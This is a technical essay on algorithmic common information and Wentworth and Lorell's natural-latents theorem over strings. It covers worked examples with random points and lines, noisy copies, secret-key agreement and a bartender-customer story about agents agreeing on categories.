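In the earlier example with the common block S, the common information is S itself, all 200,000 bits. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) describes taking overlapping pieces of one incompressible string as the easiest way to get two strings with a lot of mutual information. The common string in that case is the overlap.

No common string can be longer than the mutual information. If z adds almost nothing to x, the chain rule gives K(x) = K(z) + K(x|z), and the same holds for y and for the pair. Substituting these into the definition of I(x:y) gives

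I(x:y) = K(z) + I(x:y|z), up to logarithmic slack.

The last term is never significantly negative, so K(z) is at most I(x:y), as Chernov and colleagues prove. They also show that if K(z) equals I(x:y), any other string z′ that short programs can compute from x and from y adds almost nothing to z, since short programs can also compute the pair (z, z′) from either x or y, and the pair therefore can't contain more than I(x:y) bits either. Two agents who each extract a string of this maximum complexity have therefore extracted almost the same information.

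For pairs between full extraction and none, whether the shared information can be written down as a string can depend on how much slack we allow. Chernov and colleagues construct such a pair, which we can describe as a text and its drafts. The string x contains two drafts of each of 1,000 passages, and every draft consists of 1,000 random bits. An editor tosses a coin for each passage to choose a draft, and y is the published text. K(x) is then about 2,000,000 bits and K(y) about 1,000,000. Together, x and y take about 2,001,000 bits, because anyone who has x needs only the 1,000 coin tosses to recover y. The mutual information is therefore about 999,000 bits.

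With 1,000 bits of slack, the whole published text counts as common to x and y. With 50 bits, a program given the drafts can specify the editor's choices for only about the first 40 passages, or 4% of the text. Any single published passage is common to both strings, since about 11 bits are enough to identify it among the 2,000 drafts. But Chernov and colleagues prove that, with logarithmic slack, no one common string contains all the others. So an observer who asks for "the" redundant part of x and y has to specify a tolerance first.

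### A random point on a random line

Allowing more slack doesn't always make extraction possible. The standard example uses a finite field, a finite number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The remainders 0 to 4 form such a system if we reduce results modulo 5. The line v = 2u + 1 then passes through the point (3, 2), because 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which leaves remainder 2. There are 25 points and 25 lines of the form v = au + b, each containing five points. As in ordinary geometry, two different lines meet in at most one point.

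In a field with 2^1000 elements, specifying one element takes 1,000 bits. Suppose we choose a line v = au + b at random, and then a random point (c, d) on it. The line is specified by two elements, a and b, so its complexity is about 2,000 bits. The same is true of the point. But together they take only about 3,000 bits, since a, b and c determine d through d = ac + b. Their mutual information is therefore about 1,000 bits.

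The obvious candidates for a common string all fail. The point gives no information about the line's slope a, because lines of every slope pass through it, and the line gives no information about the point's first coordinate c, because it contains points with every possible first coordinate. A counting argument also rules out the less obvious candidates.

Suppose that short programs can compute some z of m bits from the point and from the line. Given z, the point takes only 2,000 − m further bits, so it is one of at most about M = 2^(2000−m) points. Likewise, the line is one of at most about M lines. We next count how many pairs of a point and a line through it these M points and M lines can form. If d of the lines pass through a given point, they form about d²/2 pairs of lines. Two lines meet at no more than one point, so adding up d²/2 over all the points counts each pair of lines at most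 once, and the total is at most about M²/2. The number of point-line pairs is then largest when every point lies on about √M of the lines, which gives about M√M = 2^(3000−1.5m) point-line pairs.

Given z, a program can list these pairs by running all sufficiently short programs. Specifying the actual pair's place in the list takes about 3,000 − 1.5m bits. But by the chain rule, the pair still takes 3,000 − m bits to describe once z is known. Both can be true only if m is no larger than the slack, so the point and the line have essentially no common information.

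More generally, *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* gives the bound

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|x) + 2K(z|y) + O(log n)

for a random point x and line y, and Chernov and colleagues prove the same bound for random pairs of orthogonal lines in three dimensions. For example, if z is 400 bits long and can be computed from the point with 50 bits of help, computing it from the line takes at least 150 bits of help, apart from the slack. The 1,000 bits that the point and the line share are an equation connecting them, and neither object contains those bits as a separable part.

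The complexities alone don't determine whether shared information can be extracted. Two 2,000-bit strings that begin with the same 1,000 random bits also have complexities of 2,000, 2,000 and 3,000, yet all of their shared information can be extracted. The choice of field also matters, even between fields of nearly the same size. The field with 2^1000 elements contains a field with 2^500. Romashchenko (2025), in *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings*, explains that in such a case there is a string z of about 1,500 bits that can be computed from either the point or the line with about 500 bits of help. He proves that no such z exists if the number of elements is prime. This z would be a poor summary in any case, since the point and the line would still share about 500 bits given z. Romashchenko adds that the best possible trade-off between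 the length of z and the help needed to compute it is still not fully understood.

The phenomenon extends well beyond finite geometry. Muchnik proves that every sufficiently complex string x has a partner y of about the same complexity that shares about half of x's information, but that shared half cannot be written down as a string. This proves that such partners exist, not that the objects around us are paired in this way.

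Noise provides a more ordinary case. Gács and Körner considered two long sequences in which each pair of corresponding entries is an independent draw from one joint distribution. *Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012) restates their theorem that no common information can be extracted from these sequences unless the table of joint probabilities is a block matrix. Roughly, a block matrix means that some feature of each entry in the first sequence always matches a feature of the corresponding entry in the second.

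Suppose we toss a fair coin a million times and a clerk copies the record, getting each digit wrong with probability 1%. The two records share about 919,000 bits. But either digit can be copied as a 0 or a 1, so the table has no blocks and the theorem rules out extraction. This is easiest to see for functions that must agree exactly. Any original could have produced any copy, so a function of the original that always equals a function of the copy must be constant. Copying roughly preserves the total number of heads, but the two totals share only about 2.3 bits.

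### What a natural latent requires

If z satisfies redundancy, then I(x:y) = K(z) + I(x:y|z). Mediation requires the last term to be about zero, so a natural latent over two strings must be about I(x:y) long. Conversely, any common string of that length satisfies mediation. A natural latent therefore exists only when nearly all the mutual information can be extracted, and it is then the common information.

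Each condition alone also limits the length of the summary. A redundant string can't be longer than I(x:y), and a mediating string can't be shorter. In Shannon's theory, these limits correspond to two quantities, both called "common information". *Common information in well-mixing graphs and applications to information-theoretic cryptography* (Caillat-Grenier, Romashchenko and Zyavgarov, 2024) describes Gács and Körner's version as roughly the largest part that can easily be extracted from both sources. Aaron Wyner's version, which is based on mediation, is larger than the mutual information, sometimes much larger.

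For the point and the line, the gap is about as wide as it could be. If z makes them independent, nearly every point still possible given z must lie on nearly every line still possible. Two different points can't both lie on two different lines, so z must nearly determine at least one of them, the point or the line. A mediating string therefore needs about 2,000 bits, while a redundant one can have almost none.

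This is a serious limitation for the natural abstraction hypothesis. One agent could use the line as its mediating summary and another could use the point. Each summary accounts for everything the two objects share, yet no string of significant length could be extracted from both. Gács and Körner found the same problem in Shannon's theory, so it doesn't come from replacing probabilities with program lengths. Because of this problem, a large value of I(x:y) isn't evidence of a natural latent. The hypothesis needs the further claim about physics that the parts of our world mostly resemble the strings with a common block, not the noisy copies.

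### Agreeing on a secret in public

Romashchenko and Zimand show that mutual information, even when it can't be extracted, measures the length of the longest secret key that two people can agree on over a public channel.

Suppose Alice knows the line and Bob knows the point (c, d). They want to agree on a secret key, but an eavesdropper can read all their messages. Alice sends the slope a. Bob knows that his point is on her line, so he calculates the intercept b = d − ac, and they use b as the key. The eavesdropper learns only a, which gives no information about b. The key is 1,000 bits long, which is exactly the mutual information between the line and the point.

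Romashchenko and Zimand prove that this works in general. For any two n-bit strings x and y, Alice and Bob can agree with high probability on a key of length I(x:y), up to logarithmic slack, and no protocol produces a longer one. They may use randomness, and both must know K(x), K(y) and K(x,y) in advance. The general protocol makes no assumption about how the strings arose, but it isn't computationally efficient. Its messages total about the smaller of K(x|y) and K(y|x), which is 1,000 bits in the example. If Alice and Bob share public random bits, this amount is optimal in the worst case, because a protocol that always communicated noticeably less would produce almost no key for some inputs.

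This is a good reply to the view that I(x:y) is meaningless without a string. But it doesn't restore a natural latent, because the key depends on the conversation as well as on the two objects. Bob could have sent his coordinate c first, and Alice would then have calculated d = ac + b for them to use as the key. The keys b and d are unrelated 1,000-bit strings, and nothing about the line or the point favours one over the other, so agreeing on either is a convention.

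Once a is public, though, b can be computed from the line alone and from the point alone, so background knowledge can make shared information extractable. But Muchnik and Romashchenko show in *Stability of Properties of Kolmogorov complexity under Relativization* that a random string unrelated to the objects doesn't help to extract common information from them. The slope helps Alice and Bob because it is part of Alice's line, but a shared book of random digits wouldn't help them.

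### Structure that no single part reveals

Three objects can have structure in common even when no two of them do. An example is the earlier pair of separate coin-toss records, x and y, together with the string x⊕y that marks where they differ. With 1,000 tosses in each record, all three strings together take 2,000 bits instead of 3,000, because any two determine the third. But any two are independent, so only a trivial string can be computed from each of the three separately. The trivial string doesn't mediate, since 1,000 bits of joint structure remain, so the three strings have no natural latent. Chernov and colleagues use the same strings to show that common parts don't combine as overlapping regions do, because x and y together contain all of x⊕y even though neither has anything in common with it.

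The secret-key result extends to such cases. With several people, the length of the longest key is the complexity of all the strings together minus the least communication needed for everyone to learn all of the strings. Romashchenko and Zimand apply this to three random points on one line over the field with 2^1000 elements, each held by a different person. Any two of the points are independent, but the three together take 5,000 bits instead of 6,000. Each person broadcasts 1,500 bits, and they agree on a 500-bit key. The same formula gives 500 bits for x, y and x⊕y, because any two people must broadcast at least 1,000 bits between them for the third to learn all three strings, so the total communication is at least 1,500 bits.

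Everyday objects raise a related objection to natural latents. A single atom's state doesn't show that it belongs to a dog, since an atom in the same state could be part of a cat or an elephant. If the observables are single atoms, "this is a dog" fails redundancy completely, even though it seems a natural summary of them all.

One reply is to use larger parts. A piece of tissue contains the dog's DNA, and each frame of a film shows the whole animal. This works for dogs but may not work for a precisely engineered machine whose state can't be determined from any small component. For example, the position of one arm might be consistent with several different tasks.

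We could instead weaken redundancy to require only that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the summary. Secret sharing shows why that isn't enough. In an example from *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, three people are given the shares a, a + s and a + 2s of a secret number s, where a is random and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. One share gives no information about s, but any two determine it, so s meets the weaker condition for samples of two. It still isn't a good summary of the shares, because any two shares are independent until s is known, and then each share determines the other two. The weaker condition would therefore need a further restriction before it could be used alongside mediation.

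### Structure in a single object

An alternative is to look for the structure in each object first and then compare the results. Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues tried this for images in *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (2024) and concluded that no non-trivial notion of common conceptual information is possible without strong restrictions on the allowed descriptions. If this applied to common strings in general, the algorithmic version of redundancy would also need strong restrictions to be non-trivial.

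They took two images of the same print on paper with different random textures, and measured the distance between them by how much one image helps to compress the other. The images were 97.1% different by this measure, because the texture, which is noise, accounts for almost all the bits. To remove the noise, we can split the description of an image x into a model h and the further bits needed to pick out x given h. An algorithmic sufficient statistic is a model for which the two parts together are about as short as the shortest description of x. The shortest such model is supposed to contain the structure of x, with the noise in the second part.

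According to the theorem, if the decoder, which reconstructs a sample from its model, is powerful enough, then all samples have the same structure and the conceptual distance between any two is zero. To prove this, Achille and colleagues construct a single model that searches all the other models for the one that gives a sample x the shortest total description, then uses it to encode x. This model performs as well as the best specialised model on every sample, so it is a sufficient statistic for all of them. It resembles a program for unpacking compressed files, which is short and works for any file, while everything specific to a file is in the compressed data.

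The proof assumes that the class of models includes this search procedure and that the decoder can carry out the search perfectly. If the class consists of all programs, the search may not be computable, since no general method can tell which programs will halt. Achille and colleagues call their theorem informal. They say the argument still holds for most samples, including those likely to occur as real measurements, and cite a more technical proof by Gács, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi. They also cite a result that a nontrivial shortest sufficient statistic reflects information about which programs halt rather than anything meaningful about the data.

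These results are strong evidence against deriving abstractions from one object at a time with all programs allowed as models, but they don't rule out common information between two objects. In the example with the block S, short programs recover the same 200,000 bits from x and from y, with no restriction on the class of programs. Since x and y are each incompressible, a sufficient statistic for either string treats S as noise, and S can be recognised as shared information only by comparing the two.

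Achille and colleagues respond to their theorem by allowing only descriptions in natural language. Their method therefore depends on the prompt given to the model that writes the descriptions. They compare a photograph of Notre-Dame, a pointillist painting of it, and a pointillist painting of a boat on the Seine. When the prompt is about content, the two pictures of Notre-Dame are closer, and when it is about style, the two paintings are. They regard this choice of prompt as both inevitable and useful. The definition of common information doesn't require anyone to choose between content and style, but it also gives no reason to expect a common string to be something people would call a concept. Two photographs taken with the same camera may share the pattern of its faulty pixels, and that pattern would count as common information as much as any building in the pictures.

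## Natural latents over strings: the theorem and its reach

When nearly all the information that two objects share can be extracted, the extracted string is a natural latent. This leaves open whether two agents who compress the same data differently will arrive at the same summary. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell addressed this question by proving a version of their translation theorem with strings in place of random variables and description lengths in place of entropies.

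The data are strings x₁, …, xₙ. A machine T reads two inputs and prints a string. The first input, Λ, is the same for all the data and acts as a program. The second, φᵢ, belongs to one string xᵢ and supplies whatever detail Λ leaves out. Wentworth and Lorell think of it as noise. The conditions are:

- **Mediation:** T(Λ, φᵢ) = xᵢ for every i, and the total length of Λ, φ₁, …, φₙ is within ε bits of the smallest total that achieves this.
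- **Redundancy:** for each i separately, some φ′ᵢ gives T(Λ′, φ′ᵢ) = xᵢ, and the length of Λ′ and φ′ᵢ together is within ε′ bits of the smallest that achieves this.

In symbols, mediation requires

len(Λ, φ₁, …, φₙ) ≤ ε + min len(L, f₁, …, fₙ),

where the minimum covers all L, f₁, …, fₙ such that T(L, fᵢ) = xᵢ for every i. Redundancy requires, for each i,

len(Λ′, φ′ᵢ) ≤ ε′ + min len(L, f),

where the minimum covers all L and f such that T(L, f) = xᵢ.

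The phrase "for every i" is inside the minimum in the first condition, mediation, and outside it in the second, redundancy. Mediation compares descriptions of the whole collection, which include Λ only once. Redundancy makes n comparisons, one for each string, and each counts the full length of Λ′. The competing descriptions can use a different L for each string, but Λ′ must be the same in all n comparisons.

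In the earlier example, x₁ is S followed by A and x₂ is S followed by B, where S has 200,000 bits and x₁ and x₂ have 1,000,000 each. Let Λ contain S and an instruction to print S followed by the noise string. With A and B as noise, the pair takes 1,800,000 bits and each string alone takes 1,000,000. No description can do noticeably better, so Λ meets both conditions, mediation and redundancy. If Λ instead contains S, A and B, with the numbers 1 and 2 as noise strings, the pair still takes 1,800,000 bits, so mediation holds. But x₁ alone now takes 1,800,000 bits as well, so redundancy fails. An empty Λ′, with all of x₁ or x₂ as noise, satisfies redundancy but describes the pair in 2,000,000 bits, so mediation fails.

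More generally, a detail that occurs in only one string can be in either Λ or the noise without affecting mediation. Anything that occurs in two or more strings must be in Λ, because otherwise at least two noise strings would repeat it. Redundancy excludes from Λ′ anything that even one string lacks.

These conditions are slightly stricter than the earlier ones, K(z|xᵢ) ≈ 0 for redundancy and I(x₁:x₂|z) ≈ 0 for mediation. If we add 1,000 unrelated random bits to S, x₁ and x₂ are still independent given the result, but the total description is 1,000 bits longer than necessary. The difference hardly matters for natural latents. If short programs can compute z from each xᵢ, and the strings share nothing more once z is known, then by the chain rule the shortest program for z, followed by the remaining details, is a near-shortest description of each string alone and of all of them together.

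### The theorem and its proof

If Λ mediates to within ε bits and Λ′ is redundant to within ε′ bits over the same strings, of which there must be at least two, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x₁,…,xₙ)),

where O stands for a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. In other words, a short program can compute any redundant string from any mediating string, even if two different agents found them.

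The proof expresses both conditions as diagrams. These resemble the graphs of the algorithmic Markov condition, which Janzing and Schölkopf had proposed in 2008, but each diagram has an explicit error. A diagram over strings X₁, …, Xₘ holds to within ε bits if

Σ K(Xⱼ|parents of Xⱼ) − K(X₁,…,Xₘ) ≤ ε.

The left side is the number of bits we waste by describing each string from its parents alone. The same string may appear twice in a diagram. For example, in Y ← X → Y we describe Y from X twice when once would be enough, which wastes about K(Y|X) bits. The diagram therefore holds to within a small error exactly when a short program can compute Y from X.

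Mediation gives the diagram x₁ ← Λ → x₂, with further arrows from Λ if there are more strings. To see this, note that one way to describe all the data is to let Λ be a shortest program for the entire collection and let φᵢ be the number i. The smallest possible total is therefore at most K(x₁,…,xₙ) plus slack. An agent's Λ and noise strings exceed this by at most ε. Since φᵢ tells the machine how to get from Λ to xᵢ, its length is at least K(xᵢ|Λ), again up to slack. Hence

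K(Λ) + Σ K(xᵢ|Λ) ≤ K(x₁,…,xₙ) + ε + slack.

Describing Λ and the data together can't take noticeably fewer bits than describing the data alone, so we can replace K(x₁,…,xₙ) with K(Λ,x₁,…,xₙ). The resulting inequality means that the diagram holds.

Redundancy gives Λ′ ← xᵢ → Λ′ for each i. Together, Λ′ and φ′ᵢ form a program p for xᵢ that is at most about ε′ bits longer than the shortest. The chain rule gives K(p|xᵢ) = K(p) + K(xᵢ|p) − K(xᵢ), up to slack. K(xᵢ|p) is close to zero because running p produces xᵢ, and K(p) exceeds K(xᵢ) by at most about ε′. So about ε′ bits are enough to recover p from xᵢ, and therefore also Λ′, which is part of p.

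Three rules then let us combine the diagrams. The first, which Wentworth and Lorell call the Dangly Bit Lemma, lets us attach an extra copy of Y to X in any diagram that contains X, if a short program can compute Y from X. The new arrow adds K(Y|X) to the sum of conditional complexities, and including Y can't noticeably reduce the joint complexity, so the error grows by at most K(Y|X). The other two rules apply to chains, which are diagrams with all their strings in a single line. We can start a chain from any of its strings, because K(X) + K(Y|X) and K(Y) + K(X|Y) are equal up to logarithmic slack. We can also drop a string from the middle of a chain, again with logarithmic slack.

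We start with x₁ ← Λ → x₂ and attach a copy of Λ′ to each end, which gives

Λ′ ← x₁ ← Λ → x₂ → Λ′.

Dropping x₁ and x₂ leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, and this means that K(Λ′|Λ) is small. The argument uses the mediation diagram once and the redundancy diagram twice, so the error is about ε + 2ε′ plus slack, as in the probabilistic theorem. We could also have skipped the diagrams and used the inequality

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ K(Λ′|x₁) + K(Λ′|x₂) + I(x₁:x₂|Λ),

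which holds up to logarithmic slack because the same inequality holds for all entropies.

The last step comes from *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents*, which carries it out for random variables. There the error of Y ← X → Y is the entropy H(Y|X), an average over all possible values of X and Y. In the string version, the error is K(Y|X), which is defined for a particular pair of strings. If K(Y|X) is 40, some 40-bit program turns this particular X into exactly this Y.

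The theorem needs at least two strings and would be false for one. The shortest program for a single string x satisfies both conditions, with nothing left over as noise. The empty string also satisfies them, with all of x as noise, but no short program turns the empty string into a complex x. This failure fits the earlier finding that a single object's "structure" tends to be trivial when all programs are allowed as models.

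### What two agents' latents have in common

Suppose Λ satisfies both conditions and is therefore a natural latent. Because it is redundant, a short program can compute it from any other mediating string, so it is the smallest mediator. Because it also mediates, a short program can compute any other redundant string from it, so it is the largest redundant string. If a second agent has a natural latent over the same data, both arguments apply to that latent too, so short programs convert each latent into the other and the two are nearly isomorphic.

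Suppose Alice stores the common block S itself, while Bob stores an encrypted copy along with the random 256-bit key he used. Bob's latent is 256 bits longer than it needs to be, so it satisfies each condition only to within about 256 bits. Decrypting Bob's latent gives Alice's. A program that computes Bob's latent from Alice's has to include the key, so K(Bob's latent|Alice's latent) is about 256 bits. The theorem guarantees at most about 512, because the error in Bob's redundancy counts twice and Alice's latent mediates almost exactly. The two latents therefore share nearly all of the 200,000 bits of information.

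The guarantee is empty for pairs such as the random point and the random line, which have no redundant string of significant length.

A natural latent over more than two strings requires a good deal of uniformity. If x₁ and x₂ shared 1,000 bits that x₃ lacked, every mediator would have to contain those bits and no redundant string could, so the three strings would have no natural latent. A pair usually does share more than the whole collection, and then the collection has no natural latent. A latent that is natural over a large collection is therefore also natural over any two of its members.

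### The customer and the bartender

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to a story about two Solomonoff inductors. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. One walks into a bar in a foreign country, points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The other, the bartender, checks by pointing to a drawing of the same drink on the menu, then serves one. The customer gets the drink they expected, although neither has given the other more than one or two examples of the category. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender sorted them by alcohol content, the customer might expect a blue drink and get a pink one of the same strength.

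In the simplest version, the bar serves only shots of vodka. Both inductors, the bartender and the customer, have observed the shots x₁, …, xₙ, and each has found a natural latent over them. By the theorem, the two latents are nearly isomorphic. In this model, the bartender makes a new shot by feeding a fresh incompressible noise string to his own latent. The new shot fits his latent as well as the earlier ones did, and it fits the customer's too because a short program converts his latent into hers. She can compress it into her latent plus noise, as she did with the others, so it is the kind of thing she expected. The two agree on the label and also on which features of a shot are fixed and which can vary.

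A bar with several kinds of drink needs more structure. Suppose there are eight glasses, and the inductors find one latent that is natural over x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₇, another over x₃ and x₄, and a third over x₆ and x₈. Suppose the three groups are also independent, so that describing them together saves nothing. Let each latent be 50,000 bits long, and let each glass have a further million bits of its own, such as the positions of its bubbles. Describing the glasses separately takes 8,400,000 bits, and describing each latent only once reduces the total to 8,150,000.

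There is at most one way to divide the glasses like this. Suppose we draw a line between any two glasses that share information. Two glasses are then connected exactly when they are of the same type, because glasses of the same type share a non-empty latent and the groups are independent of each other. The types are therefore the connected groups. Within each group, the theorem ensures that the customer's latent and the bartender's are nearly isomorphic. When the customer points at x₇, the bartender finds it in the group with x₁, x₂ and x₅ and makes another drink from that group's latent.

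This account assumes that both inductors have observed exactly the same glasses and have already divided the bar into the same eight strings, which Wentworth and Lorell describe as their most egregious simplification. Where such strings come from in a physical world is a separate problem. The account also assumes that both inductors measure description length on the same machine, though the theorem can allow for different machines by adding the length of a translator to the errors. Finally, the argument for a unique division into types assumes that two glasses either share information or don't. With a tolerance, someone has to decide whether two glasses with 90 bits in common are connected, and Wentworth and Lorell leave that open. They note that any two members of a type are enough to determine its latent, so a few misplaced glasses should do little harm if each type has many members.

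Shared background knowledge seems to be the most important assumption. Real drinks of different types have a lot in common because they are all liquids in glasses. Suppose these common features account for 30,000 bits in every glass. Then every pair shares information, so all eight glasses form a single group. This group has no natural latent, because glasses of the same type share 80,000 bits and glasses of different types share only 30,000. The three types reappear if both inductors already know what a glass of liquid looks like and the machine can consult this knowledge without adding to the length of a program. Wentworth and Lorell give such conditioning as the main reason to expect simple structures in a complicated world. The inductors need to condition only on things that each expects the other to know.

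But background knowledge can also remove the types. Two bartenders might know the same 1,000 recipes by heart. If the machine can consult the recipes, specifying which one a drink follows takes only about 10 bits, so two drinks of the same type share only about 10 bits, too few for the theorem to detect. The theory would then not help the two people who should find it easiest to understand each other. They can avoid this by leaving the recipes out of the background, but then the types depend on what they choose to leave out. Wentworth and Lorell's best but unproved guess is that natural latents also organise most background knowledge, which would let agents coordinate on that too.

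### Do natural latents over strings exist?

The theorem compares natural latents but doesn't show that any exist. In a review of the work, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, identified this as the main gap but was otherwise favourable. The idea still works when strings replace random variables, which suggested to her that it is useful for the foundations of agency and isn't merely a by-product of relying too heavily on Bayesian networks.

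Kosoy also suggested constructing an example from a high-complexity program Λ that halts on every input. Each string xᵢ is the output of Λ on a long random string φᵢ. She thought Λ would then be a natural latent over x₁, …, xₙ with high probability, but she wasn't certain.

As stated, the construction doesn't always work. Let Λ be a program that prints its input, with 50,000 random bits of code added that it never runs. It halts on every input, and its complexity is about 50,000 bits. But each output is just φᵢ, with no trace of the unused code. Describing xᵢ using Λ takes 50,000 bits more than describing it directly, so redundancy fails by that amount. Mediation fails by the same amount, because a shorter program that prints its input would work equally well for the whole collection.

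The code can also fail even when every output uses it. Let Λ contain a table with 1,000 rows of 50 random bits each. Given a noise string, Λ uses the first few digits to choose a row, then prints the row number, the row's contents and the rest of the noise. With 30,000 outputs, including the table shortens their joint description, since it takes 50,000 bits but saves 50 bits per output. Mediation therefore holds. But although the outputs together reveal the table, a single output reveals only one row, so redundancy fails by nearly 50,000 bits.

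A program whose outputs share an incompressible block satisfies both conditions. Let Λ print a fixed random string of 50,000 bits and then copy out its noise string, a million random bits. Each output almost certainly has a complexity of about 1,050,000 bits, the combined length of Λ and φᵢ, so redundancy holds. Eight outputs have a joint complexity of about 8,050,000 bits, the combined length of Λ and all the noise, so mediation holds too. A short program can recover Λ from any one of its outputs, which isn't true of the other two programs. Kosoy's construction works in general if this is added as a requirement. Recoverability gives redundancy by the chain rule. Mediation follows because the noise strings are almost certainly independent, and applying a known function to independent strings can't make them share information. Neither Kosoy nor Wentworth and Lorell carry out these checks,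 but the results follow directly from the definitions.

So natural latents over strings exist and are easy to construct, but this doesn't show that a typical part of the world has one. The requirement that every part contain the whole latent is as strong here as it was for common information in general, and the construction meets it by design.

Kosoy also saw a possible connection with sophistication, which is roughly the length of a string's shortest algorithmic sufficient statistic. That statistic resembles Λ′ in the redundancy condition, and the further bits needed to pick out the string resemble φ′ᵢ. But sophistication concerns one object, whereas a natural latent has to work for several objects and account for everything they share.

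### Latents too short for the theorem

The bound on K(Λ′|Λ) contains slack that even perfect compression can't remove. For the eight glasses, the logarithm of the joint complexity is about 23 bits. The proof uses the chain rule several times, each with an error of that order, and the numbers that identify the eight strings take about 60 bits more. The total seems likely to be a few hundred bits, not counting constants that depend on the machine.

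A slack of 300 bits is negligible for a 50,000-bit latent, because the two inductors could disagree about at most 0.6% of it. But the theorem doesn't help if the latent is shorter than the slack. For example, a gas temperature given to three digits takes about 10 bits, so a program of a little over 10 bits can compute it from any input. Guaranteeing that a program of at most 300 bits can do so adds nothing.

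Short strings also pass the tests too easily. Adding a few arbitrary bits to a natural latent makes each description only a few bits longer, which is well within a tolerance of hundreds of bits. Under a point mass, even the third decimal of one molecule's speed qualified as a natural latent of the gas. Using program lengths solves this problem for large summaries, but not for those shorter than the tolerance. This is a problem because temperature and pressure, the usual examples of natural abstractions, are short lists of numbers. The theorem is better suited to something like the genome of a species, which is long and occurs in full in every cell.

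The slack also grows with the number of strings. If there were 1,000 glasses, each index would take about 18 bits in self-delimiting form, or 18,000 bits in total, and the guarantee would be weak even for a latent of 50,000 bits. Wentworth and Lorell accept this because the slack doesn't grow with the complexity of each string, and they are mainly interested in strings that are rich in detail. For the probabilistic theorem, where the error also grows with the number of observables, they recommend grouping the observables, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. We can similarly join the glasses into two long strings, so that there are only two indices.

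However, grouping can change which summaries are natural. If we divide the 30,000 outputs of the program with the 1,000-row table into two batches of 15,000, each batch almost certainly contains every row, so a short program can recover the whole table from either one. The table is then a natural latent between the batches, even though it isn't one between individual outputs. So the theorem guarantees agreement only between agents who divide the data in the same way.

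### Agents who predict differently

The probabilistic theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not always small disagreements between the agents about the probabilities of the observables, because a slight change in a distribution can change its entropy a lot. Suppose Alice thinks that two sensors will both read zero with probability 0.999, and that otherwise both will show the same random million-bit string. Bob is certain that both will read zero, so their distributions differ by only one part in a thousand. Yet Alice's natural latent, the shared reading, has an entropy of about 1,000 bits under her distribution, while Bob's latent can be a constant that gives no information about it.

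Wentworth has pointed to the string version as one way around this problem, since it contains no distribution for the agents to disagree about. If one agent has a worse model of the data, that agent's descriptions are longer than necessary, and the excess counts towards ε and ε′. If the customer's descriptions of the drinks are each 500 bits too long, the guarantee loosens by at most about 1,000 bits in either direction, which is 2% of a 50,000-bit latent. Something similar might explain how a concept survives a discovery. When people learned that water is H₂O, their predictions about it changed, so the old and new theories lacked the exact agreement that the probabilistic theorem requires. In the string version, the old concept still translates into the new one as long as the old theory's descriptions of water weren't much longer than the new theory's.

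A critic has objected that this doesn't relax the assumption of agreement, since the two agents must now observe exactly the same data points. I think the objection is correct, but the new assumption is different and sometimes weaker. Agents with the same records no longer have to agree about what else might have happened, which helps when the world happens only once. But a customer and a bartender who look at the same glass from opposite sides of the bar receive different strings. The theorem doesn't apply to them unless a short program can convert one view into the other, and random noise in their eyes is enough to rule out such a program.

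*Abstraction as a Generalization of Algorithmic Markov* looks for redundancy between the agents' world models instead of in their data. It breaks two models' computations into a graph of smaller steps, whose final nodes produce each model's predictions. The graph must be one of the shortest ways to represent both models. Following the arrows back from the two sets of predictions leads to the steps both models use, which are the shared abstractions. The method needs only the models' input-output behaviour, not access to their internal workings. But the earlier extraction problem remains, since two models could be related like the random point and the random line.

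### Categories and preferences

Kosoy raised a further doubt about whether natural latents explain how people form categories. Which categories are useful to an agent depends partly on what it wants and on which features of its universe matter for its decisions, but compression treats every bit alike. A customer with a nut allergy cares more about whether a drink contains almond syrup than about the rest of the recipe, but this fact might take up only a few of the 50,000 bits in the latent.

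The theorem partly answers this. If you can tell from any glass of a certain type that it contains almond, then "contains almond" is a redundant string over that type, and a short program can compute it from the natural latent. The customer's category is therefore available to any agent that has the latent. (This is trivial for a single yes-or-no fact, which is far shorter than the slack, but the result also holds for longer features.) The theorem can't explain why she sorts drinks by this feature when the bartender sorts them by the whole recipe.

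Some categories are also useful to more agents than others, whatever their preferences. The features common to all cats are relevant wherever there is a cat, whereas one cat's genome is relevant only near that cat. An agent chosen at random is therefore more likely to need the common features, although the cat's vet may need the genome. This is a reason to expect many agents to use widely repeated latents, but it depends on how often agents encounter things, which the conditions for strings don't include.

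Kosoy suggested that rate-distortion theory might capture some of what is missing. This branch of information theory deals with lossy compression, which aims to use as few bits as possible while keeping the errors acceptable. It requires a distortion measure, a rule for how bad each kind of error is. For the customer with the allergy, a missed almond would be much worse than a wrong shade of blue. The agent would have to supply this rule, since the strings x₁, …, xₙ don't determine it.

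## Condensation over strings, and the coin whose bias disappears

The eight glasses in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* had no natural latent once we supposed that each carries 30,000 bits about being a drink in a glass and 50,000 bits about its type.

Condensation, which Sam Eisenstat introduced in a 2025 paper, allows many latents instead of one, and each latent contributes to a subset of the observations. A description of the bar can therefore have one latent for drinks in general, one for each type of drink, and one for the details specific to each glass.

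Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, explains the theory in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. A clerk has a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Guests may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched, regardless of how much text is stored or how much thinking the clerk does. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, a separate notebook on differential equations reduces the text fetched when a guest asks about both subjects, because the clerk fetches the shared material only once. If guests could ask only one question at a time, the clerk would do just as well with one self-contained notebook per question, and there would be no reason to separate out shared concepts.

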